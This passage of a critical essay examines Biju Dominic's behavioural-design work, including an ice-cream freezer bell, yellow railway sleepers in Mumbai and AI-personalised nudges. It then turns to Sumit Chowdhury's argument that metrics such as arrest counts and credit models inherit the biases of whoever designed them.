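An ice-cream maker, for instance, asked Final Mile why its advertising and discounts weren't producing enough sales. Dominic's team watched shoppers in supermarkets and saw children rush to the freezer while adults picked up a pack and put it back. The team concluded that the adults felt guilty, and suggested playing the bell of an old-fashioned ice-cream seller's bicycle beside the freezer to remind them of childhood. Sales rose by 55%, according to The Week. The review mentions no comparison with similar shops that didn't play the bell, so it is hard to say how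 much of the increase came from nostalgia and how much from the sound drawing attention to the freezer.

Dominic's railway project in Mumbai is a better argument for the method. People were dying as they crossed the tracks even though they could see the trains coming. His team realised that the brain is bad at judging the speed of a large approaching object, and had some of the sleepers painted yellow so that people could gauge a train's speed. The paint gave them information they needed when they needed it. That is much closer to exformation than the bell, which gave shoppers no information about the ice cream.

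AI lets a firm fit such cues to each person. In *The invisible hand*, Dominic describes a fitness app that studies when each user is usually active, sends a prompt just before then, and asks for 1% more than the day before. That daily increase could not continue for a year, because someone who began at 4,000 steps would then have to walk about 150,000 a day. The company behind the app is Fractal, an AI and analytics firm that owns Final Mile and employs Dominic as its chief evangelist. Fractal therefore sells what he recommends when he says that AI should produce less information and better cues.

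In Branding in Asia's *Biju Dominic on the Final Second Before Action*, Dominic tells marketers that AI has made "hyper-personalised persuasion far more achievable", and he denies that influencing people below their conscious awareness is manipulation. He accepts that others could misuse the method, and argues that understanding it helps people resist them. But his own commercial work also raises the question of manipulation. In the book, he describes proposing that a chocolate brand reach people when their glucose levels drop and they crave sugar.

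On a phone screen, a good sales cue can look like a good summary, which leaves out what the reader already knows. But the cue may leave out the reasons against buying. An Indian bank that asks an AI to shorten its loan terms to one friendly line could get either. The bank could find out which by asking borrowers afterwards what they will pay in total and what happens if they miss an instalment.

### Sumit Chowdhury on measurement

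Founding Fuel's *When Numbers Lie*, published on 17 December 2025, is a conversation with Sumit Chowdhury, a former president of the telecom company Reliance Jio. It names no interviewer and is missing from the site's list of Assisi's contributions, so it should not be credited to him. Chowdhury argues that every number reflects somebody's choice of what to count, and that people forget how they arrived at it, as seems to have happened with the 77 bits. His main example is arrests, which police forces use as a proxy for crime. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but one gets 60 patrols and the other 40, and each patrol makes an arrest every other day. The districts then record 30 and 20 arrests a day. If the police reassign patrols in proportion to arrests, the first district gets 60 again, and the figures seem to confirm that it has more crime. Chowdhury thinks AI inherits such mistakes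 from its training data, and that models which score credit risk or toxic language are themselves measuring tools that people designed and should check. An Indian lender has a similar problem when its model learns only from people who received loans, because it never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Testing the model on more past loans can show how often it misjudges borrowers like those, but not how often it misjudges the people it turned away. To learn that, the lender would have to make small loans to some of them.
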